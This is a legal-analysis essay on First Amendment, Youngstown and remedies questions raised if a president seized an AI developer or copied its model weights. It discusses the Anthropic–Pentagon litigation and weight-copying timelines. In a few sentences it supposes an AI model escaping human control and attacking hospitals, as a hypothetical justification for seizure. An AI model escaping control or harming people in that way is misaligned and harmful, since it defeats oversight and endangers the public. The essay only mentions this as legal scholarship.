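*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is stronger authority. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

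The Second Circuit limited that protection in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hackers' magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs for copying, and a 1998 copyright statute banned the distribution of such programs. The court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because Congress was targeting what the program did on a computer rather than what a reader might learn from it.

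Courts judge rules of this kind by a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a man had burned his draft card in protest. The government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message, and it may restrict no more speech than that reason requires. The restriction must also lie within the government's constitutional power, a condition lawyers seldom argue about. A president acting without a statute could fail this condition before a judge weighed the danger of the code. His lawyers could answer that the condition concerns the government as a whole, which could certainly regulate dangerous software through Congress, but they would then concede most of the *Youngstown* argument.

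### Whether weights are speech

A developer defending its weights as speech would start with the choices its staff made in training. They decide which texts the model learns from, write the principles it should follow and reward some answers over others, and the weights store the results. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company can be expressing itself when it decides which posts to show, and training a model is somewhat like setting an editorial policy. The weights are also equipment for producing text, and the Court has applied the First Amendment to materials that are not themselves speech. In 1983, it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use.

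The main argument against First Amendment protection for weights is that people don't read them. A programmer can learn an idea from source code, but a reader can learn nothing from a list of a trillion numbers, none of which a person chose. People copy the file to run it. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, and Mark and Scher likewise conclude that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as denying protection to object code, the form of a program that computers run, but the Ninth Circuit panel left that question open.

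Almost nobody reads model weights, but some researchers study them to find out how a model represents ideas, and publish what they find. This does not show that weights are speech, because researchers also learn from things that are not speech, as biologists do from virus samples.

No reported decision seems to have settled the matter. The nearest rulings concern what a model produces. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida heard a suit against the chatbot maker Character Technologies, brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. At an early stage of the case, Conway refused to treat the chatbot's answers as speech because she thought the company had not explained why words generated by a language model are speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive those words. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform's owners still make an expressive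 choice when they leave an AI model to decide which posts are hateful. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, without giving the model any rights of its own.

A court would most likely follow *Corley* by assuming that weights have some expressive content, then asking why the government wants to control them. That approach would help the government if the president feared what a model could do to a power grid, but not if the president disliked its answers about politics.

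### Copying the weights or retraining the model

If officials copy the weights and run them inside the government, the developer can still publish and sell as before. Its speech claim is weak because nobody has stopped it from speaking or made it say anything. It has better objections based on property, searches and the president's lack of authority. The Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that the First Amendment does not stop police with a proper warrant from searching even a newspaper, though Congress gave publishers more protection by statute two years later. Copying customers' conversations along with the weights would be more serious, because people who expect officials to read their questions may stop asking them.

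An order to retrain the model is different because the government would be dictating what the developer creates. Justice Jackson wrote the leading opinion against compelled speech, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), which held that public schools could not force students to salute the flag. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer produce wedding sites whose message she rejected. A developer would argue that being forced to retrain a model to help with tasks it had taught the model to refuse is the same kind of compulsion. Apple made a similar argument against the FBI in a California case in 2016, but the government dropped its request before a judge ruled.

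The government's best precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had required universities that took federal money to admit military recruiters to their law schools on equal terms with other employers. The Court found no compelled speech, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. A model retrained for the army's private use is similar, because soldiers would know whose instructions it followed and the developer could publicly say it disapproved.

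That defence fails if the president orders changes to the model that the public uses. If he ordered that it give favourable answers about his policies, the government would plainly be choosing between viewpoints, which courts almost never allow. An order to make it refuse requests for working cyberattacks would be much easier to defend, because the government's concern would be what the answers do, not the views they express.

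Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did not squarely raise the retraining question, because dropping a contract term falls short of being forced to build a different Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the two disputed limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

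### Forbidding publication

The Pentagon Papers case would be an obstacle for a president who wanted to stop a developer from releasing its weights, or its researchers from publishing a method. In June 1971 *The New York Times* began printing extracts from a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop it. No statute authorised such an order, so the government's lawyers relied on the president's power over foreign affairs and his position as commander in chief, which are two of the sources of authority a president would cite for seizing an AI developer.

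The newspapers won 6–3 in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). Justices Black and Douglas, who had voted against Truman nineteen years earlier, stressed that no act of Congress supported the restraint. Justice Byron White would not accept that inherent power extended to such a restraint, at least without legislation. Justice Potter Stewart could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

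Justice Thurgood Marshall hardly discussed free speech. He cited *Youngstown* for the principle that Congress makes the laws and the president executes them, and wrote that the Constitution did not provide for "government by injunction". Congress had refused in 1917 to let the president ban publication of defence information in wartime, and it had not adopted a 1957 proposal to punish anyone who disclosed secret documents. Marshall used this history much as Frankfurter had used the 1947 vote on seizures.

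His reasoning would help a developer even if a court decided that weights are not speech, because it depends on who may make the rule, whatever the rule forbids. If weights are speech, the developer can also invoke Stewart's standard, which would require a president to prove that the release would surely cause grave and immediate harm. Test results showing what a model might do if misused would probably not meet that standard.

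*United States v. Progressive* (1979) shows how much a statute can help the government restrain publication. A magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the disclosure of such information and lets the government ask for an injunction. Judge Robert Warren, in Wisconsin, granted one. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and because a specific statute covered Morland's article. He also thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. The government abandoned the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court reviewed his decision.

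The government could make a stronger case about the danger of published weights than about that of Morland's article. A reader of the article would still have needed bomb material and factories, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only computers. But no AI statute gives a president the authority that the Atomic Energy Act gave the government in 1979. Opponents can also argue that one trial judge's order, never tested on appeal, is weak support for any prior restraint.

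Congress could pass a statute requiring a license to release models. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept such a scheme if it has adequate procedures, even if models count as speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted a ban to last. A president who simply ordered a developer not to publish would have given it neither of those protections.

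### Classifying research

Research papers don't raise the doubts that weights do, because people write them for other people to read. Mark and Scher call classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. They think the First Amendment protects academic work and probably company research too, though perhaps less strongly. The government would have to meet a standard like Stewart's, and they suggest its case might depend on persuading a court that the threat of AI escaping human control meets that standard.

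A president ordinarily cannot classify a private laboratory's own discoveries, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. If officials seized and ran the developer, they could claim that the government controlled everything on its servers and classify it, turning an industrial measure into a way to silence researchers.

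Researchers at a seized company would be in a stronger legal position than intelligence officers. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. The researchers would have made no such promise to the government, and those who resigned before signing one could argue that they were free to publish their general knowledge, within the limits of their duties to the company.

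### The exemption for information

Congress wrote a free-speech limit into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute that presidents use most often for economic emergencies. The act does not let a president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Its examples include books, films, compact discs and news feeds.

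This exemption has already helped stop a president from restricting a technology company. In 2020 Trump used the statute against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked his restrictions, in part because users' videos were informational materials and a ban on the app would indirectly regulate them. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law requiring TikTok's owner to sell it or leave the American market, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025.

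Harvard Law Review considers Claude Fable 5 and its answers arguably informational materials. Legion, the company that sued over the export order of June 2026, made that argument in its complaint, but the dismissal of the suit left the question open. The Treasury's sanctions rules limit the exemption for informational materials to those that already exist, so a chatbot's answers may not qualify, because it composes each one on request. A finished file of weights does already exist, but the government would argue that a buyer wants it for its function as a machine and not for any content it expresses.

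The exemption also restricts only one statute. Commerce relied on a different law for the Fable order, although Commerce's regulations have a comparable exception for published software. That exception would more clearly cover weights that a developer had released publicly for download than weights it had kept secret. A president who claimed inherent power would argue that the exemption did not apply to him. The developer would reply that Congress had considered emergency control of information and refused it, which puts him in Jackson's third category.

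### The retaliation ruling

Anthropic has won one free-speech case against the government, and it did so without proving that Claude is speech. Lin based her ruling on what the company and Amodei had said in public about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials may not punish someone for protected speech, even through an action that would be lawful if taken for another reason.

The government argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no protected speech. In her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin answered that Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of frontier AI, a matter of public concern. She found the punishment severe enough to deter others from speaking. As evidence of motive, she quoted officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and the four-page memorandum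 justifying the designation relied on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Once a company has shown this much, the government must prove it would have done the same anyway. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk in a company that refused the terms quietly. Lin did not believe it. The same limits had been in place for two years. In that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The punishment came the day after Amodei published a statement refusing the terms. The day after the designation became final, Emil Michael, who had signed the memorandum, wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

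Anthropic's speech claim succeeded against the presidential order, but its *Youngstown* claim failed. The company argued that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic's passing references to procurement statutes did not show that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling has little bearing on a seizure, since Trump was directing his own agencies' purchases and took nothing from Anthropic.

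According to the law firm Jones Walker, Lin made her earlier temporary injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay. The government had appealed the temporary injunction in April, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal the final ruling too.

The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of motive in September, when it upheld the designation under the other statute. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, not for its advocacy. The two courts were judging somewhat different acts. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. The Washington case concerned the Pentagon's own supply chain,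 and the official reason is easier to believe for that narrower measure.

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the panel ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government answers that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November.

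### How motive could sink a seizure

A president might have a respectable argument for seizing a developer, either because a statute arguably covers the seizure or because the danger resembles the attack that Justice Burton had in mind. He might still lose in court if officials had spent the previous month denouncing the company's politics. The developer would quote those officials, and the government would have to show that it would have seized the company even if it had stayed silent. That should be easy if a model had escaped and was attacking hospitals, but hard if a rival with an equally capable model had praised the president and had not been seized.

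Lin's reasoning would apply more strongly to a seizure. Courts allow the government some latitude in choosing suppliers, but she refused to apply that looser standard because the measures against Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract, and a seizure would go further still. Congress also could not easily keep a constitutional claim against a seizure out of court. Lawfare cites *Webster v. Doe* (1988), under which courts can still hear constitutional claims despite a statute limiting judicial review, unless Congress clearly meant to exclude them.

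The president's lawyers would cite *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Court upheld a ban on travellers from several countries despite Trump's hostile remarks about Muslims, because the order had a plausible security reason on its face. But that case concerned the entry of foreigners, where a statute gave him wide discretion, and a court might defer to him less in a case about an American company. A victory for the developer might not last. Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, and a president who lost because of his motives could try again with a better-documented justification and fewer public posts.

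### Which takeovers raise a strong claim

A seizure for reasons unconnected with speech does not become a First Amendment case merely because the target's business involves speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. Two concurring justices added that the case would be different if officials had used the prostitution as a pretext for closing a shop whose books they disliked. When the Court upheld the TikTok law, it doubted that a rule about who controls a company directly regulates speech, but assumed for the sake of argument that it does.

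A developer would therefore have a weak free-speech claim if officials took a copy of its weights for military use, or took control of one model for a weekend to stop an attack. It would have a strong claim if the president took over the company to silence its executives, stop its researchers from publishing, or change what its public model tells people.

The free-speech claim against an open-ended takeover for security reasons would be weak at first but would grow stronger. Sawyer could run a steel company with views only on wages and output. An official running a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have to decide which questions about elections, war and the president it should answer, and leaving the old rules in place would also be a decision. Users, as well as the company's owners, could challenge each change the official made.

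## What a court can undo once model weights are copied

A judge who found the seizure unlawful could order an official to restore any chatbot rules he had rewritten. Copying the model's weights on the first night would be much harder to undo. The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days, and their lawsuit helps explain what an AI developer could and could not recover.

### The steel case by date

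The steel companies' lawyers were at a federal judge's home within half an hour of the end of Truman's broadcast on 8 April 1952, asking for an order against the seizure. The judge set a hearing for 11:30 the next morning, which a different judge, Alexander Holtzoff, conducted. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1952), Holtzoff refused to issue a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that preserves the existing situation until a court can hear the dispute fully. He reasoned that the companies' own managers were still running the mills and that the government's lawyers had conceded the companies could sue for damages whether or not the seizure was lawful. He was also reluctant to block the president indirectly through an order against Secretary Sawyer. He said the companies could apply again if Sawyer displaced the managers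 or took over labour relations.

On 29 April, Judge David Pine of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the companies, holding that the seizure was illegal and the damage irreparable. The steelworkers walked out within minutes. On 30 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted five to four to suspend Pine's injunctions. The majority in *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co* (1952) saw "at least a serious question" about his view, partly because the Supreme Court had recently ruled that the government had to pay for the seized Pewee coal mine.

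The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. Its order in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) left Sawyer in control of the mills for the time being but forbade him to change any term of employment unless the companies and the union agreed. The justices heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled on 2 June. Within minutes of the ruling, Truman ordered Sawyer to return the mills.

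The condition in the Court's order of 3 May is the part of this history most useful to an AI developer. The Court let the government keep the mills and stopped only the imposition of new wage terms, which a later ruling could not reverse. The companies had asked for this condition. The Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company's *Memorandum on Behalf of Respondents* argued that any wage terms Sawyer imposed "cannot be undone", because the union would treat them as the starting point for all later bargaining. The government had warned that changing the terms of the stay would probably bring on another stoppage.

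### Why returning the mills worked

Only one party at a time can possess a steel mill, so the companies regained full possession when Sawyer gave the mills up. The same managers had run them throughout, under the same contracts, and wages had not changed. The owners did not recover everything, because some of the damage from government operation was hard to measure, as the U.S. Supreme Court had expected. The union also struck again, for more than fifty days, until Truman threatened to use the Selective Service Act procedure he had chosen not to use in April. But the companies had been facing that strike before the seizure.

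If officials copy a developer's weights, the developer still has its own file, so an order to return the weights would give it nothing. The developer needs the government to delete every copy it holds, and a court has no simple way to make that happen.

### Twenty-eight minutes

Suppose a developer's model has 1.05 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they would fill about 2.1 terabytes, or 16.8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would move them in 28 minutes.

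If officials had started copying such a file when Truman finished speaking, they would have finished at about the time the companies' lawyers reached the judge's home. They could have made about two dozen copies before Holtzoff's hearing the next morning, and about 2,800 in the 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled.

This calculation assumes that the line runs at full speed, that the storage at both ends keeps up, and that nobody has to wait for permission. At half speed the transfer would take 56 minutes. Access and security checks could add much more time. If a limit like Anthropic's on data leaving its systems held the transfer to 100 megabits a second, it would take nearly 47 hours, long enough for a judge to hold a hearing.

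A developer's defences against theft, such as a limit on data transfers, would also delay officials trying to copy the weights. But an official in charge of the company could tell the staff to lift the limit and fire anyone who refused. Officials could also carry drives out of the building. A cloud company that already holds a working copy of the model might not need to move anything.

### Orders a judge could make

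The most effective order forbids copying before it starts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order for up to fourteen days, without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Pine held that a court can issue an injunction against a cabinet secretary even if it cannot issue one against the president. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the secretary, including a cloud company. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because the developer and the cloud company could look in their records for a two-terabyte transfer. Holtzoff's invitation to come back if things got worse would be useless to a developer, because officials would already have the weights by then.

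If officials have already made a copy, the judge could order them to delete it. They can wipe or shred the drives and swear they did, and an expert can confirm that the drives are unreadable, but nobody can confirm that no other copy exists. Investigators can search for exact duplicates using a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

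A court can order the government to return data, but the order cannot make leaked information secret again. In 2004, federal agents investigating steroids in baseball had a warrant for ten players' drug-test records and also took the results of hundreds of others. Judges rightly ordered the government to return the extra data, and it appealed. In 2009, while the appeals were still going on, the names of several players who had tested positive reached the press.

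Secrecy would make deletion harder to verify. If officials had moved the weights to a classified network, the developer's engineers could not inspect that network without security clearances, which the executive branch grants. The government might also invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), and refuse to say where the copy had gone. A judge can sometimes examine secret evidence in private, but few judges could tell from a server's contents which model it was running or what that model was derived from.

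A court would also have difficulty dealing with models that officials derived from the copy. If an agency retrained the copy on intelligence reports, the weights would no longer match the developer's, and the agency would object to letting the developer's experts test the model because it might reveal classified information. If the agency instead trained a second model on the copy's answers, that model would contain none of the developer's weights. The agency could then delete the copy, truthfully report the deletion, and keep much of the benefit.

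A court could order officials to destroy the copied weights and any models derived from them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete pictures it should not have kept and the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. But Everalbum had agreed to a settlement with a regulator that could investigate it. A judge in a seizure case would depend heavily on the word of the officials who took the weights.

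A ban on using the copy would require less proof, because the judge would not need to know that every copy was gone. An official who ran the model could face punishment for contempt of court. The ban would work well against a service that thousands of federal employees used, because somebody would notice a violation, but poorly against a small secret programme. It also could not erase what officials had already learned from the model.

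Court-supervised custody comes closest to what the Supreme Court did on 3 May 1952. A neutral custodian would hold an encrypted copy, and the judge could split the key between the developer and the government so that neither could open the file alone. The government would know that a copy would survive if something happened to the original, and the developer would know that nobody was running that copy. But this works only if the file goes straight to the custodian. It also creates another target for foreign spies, and courts have little experience keeping them out. I expect a judge would use it mainly when officials have good reason to fear that the developer will lose or destroy the original.

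### Hooe's basement

Judges usually refuse an injunction if money would make up for the harm. The steel companies might not have been able to recover money, because in Hooe v. United States (1910), a dispute over rent for a basement, the Supreme Court had held that the government did not owe compensation when officials took property without authority from Congress.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hooe v. United States* (1910), the government is not liable for property that an official takes without authority from Congress, and the owner can only ask Congress for help. The case began with a building in Washington that the Interior Department rented for the Civil Service Commission in 1900. The lease excluded the basement, but the commission occupied most of it anyway and was still there five years later. Congress repeatedly refused to provide as much rent as the owners wanted.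 They sued for $9,000, part of it for the basement, and lost. The Court said an unauthorized taking "is not the act of the Government", a line Pine quoted in the steel case.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule again in *United States v. North American Co.* (1920), and later in the case of a man whose leased boats an army engineer had taken back without authority. The boat case could be heard only because Congress passed a special act, so an owner who asks Congress for help may need one too.

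Truman's lawyers had told Holtzoff that if the seizure was illegal, the companies could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people seek damages for wrongs by federal employees. Pine rejected that argument because the Act excludes claims arising from employees' carrying out a regulation, even an invalid one. According to the companies' memorandum, the government had dropped the argument by the time it reached the Supreme Court. Black left open whether the companies could recover money for an illegal seizure, citing *Hooe* and a later case that pointed the other way, and treated the doubt as a reason to rule at once.

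It is still unclear whether the government must compensate people for losses caused by an order it had no authority to issue. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped landlords from evicting many tenants, and in 2021 the Supreme Court concluded that the agency had probably exceeded its powers. Landlords then sued for compensation. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the government replied that the order could not support their claim because it was unauthorised.

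The trial court accepted that defence, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, rejected it in 2024. Under Judge Sharon Prost's majority opinion, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, an illegal act counts as authorised if officials were acting "within the general scope of their duties", for example by carrying out an act of Congress in good faith. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, relying on *Hooe*, according to LexPlug's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*. The full court declined to rehear the case in June 2025 (Vail, Unikowsky and Murray, 2025, *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*).

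The landlords' victory would help an AI developer less than it first appears. The CDC had misread a statute, whereas a president relying on inherent power would not be claiming to act under one. The majority also said that an act which defies Congress's clearly expressed intent will probably count as unauthorised. To get an injunction, the developer would argue that the president had acted without Congress or against its will, and proving this would largely undermine its own claim for compensation. Even if a court found the government liable, the developer would still have to show that a secret copy had caused it a financial loss.

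All this supports an early injunction. If a judge allows the copying because the developer can sue later, the developer may be left with a lawsuit it cannot win.

### Harm that neither side could reverse

The government can also argue that the harm it fears is irreversible, because no court could recover weights that a foreign state stole while the case was pending. Wasil and colleagues warn that the theft or leak of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. The appeals court that suspended Pine's injunctions stressed that judges may act to prevent irreparable injury to the public as well as to the parties. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the navy's use of sonar in training, despite possible harm to whales, largely because it deferred to officers' judgement of what the training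 required.

Pine's opinion shows the risk of dismissing such predictions. He noted that the disaster the government predicted depended on a strike, and he refused to assume that Congress would fail to pass a law to prevent it. The steelworkers struck as soon as he ruled, before Congress could have acted. Pine had also written that a strike would do less harm than recognising an unlimited presidential power. A judge could reasonably conclude that about a few weeks without steel, but the conclusion would be harder to defend if a hostile state were about to steal a model it could keep for good.

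Still, the orders that would address these two fears are usually compatible. If officials are afraid of theft, they can guard the original, disconnect it from the internet and remove a suspected insider's access. A second copy would give thieves another target. An order against copying would therefore interfere little with the government's plans if it wants to keep the weights safe, but a great deal if it wants to use them. If the government needs the model for one night to stop an attack, the judge could let officials use it on the developer's own machines, with a record of every request. A developer that wants the court's protection could also promise not to move the weights while the case is pending.

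The government's argument is strongest when the developer cannot protect the original weights, perhaps because an intruder already controls its network. A judge might then let officials move the weights to a safer place, on condition that they keep no other copy and do not run the model.

### The first hours

Holtzoff thought that the president's power to seize plants was too important to decide "summarily". A judge in an AI case could agree with him and still stop the copying, because the order would leave the constitutional question open. Before deciding, the judge would want sworn answers to some practical questions:

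- Has a copy already left the developer's systems? If so, where is it, who can open it, and has anyone run it or trained another model with it?
- Is a transfer under way, and who is able to stop it? That may be an engineer at a cloud company whom neither side has mentioned.
- Does the president rely on a statute or only on the Constitution?
- What do officials want to do with the weights in the next few days: guard them, test them, run them or give them to someone else?
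- What theft or attack do they expect, how soon, and why would guarding the original not be enough?
- If the seizure turns out to be unlawful, will the government agree in writing that it must pay, and under which law?

The judge could hear classified answers in private. Officials should be able to say within an hour whether they have copied the weights and why they want them. If they need longer, the judge can order them to leave the weights in place until they can answer.
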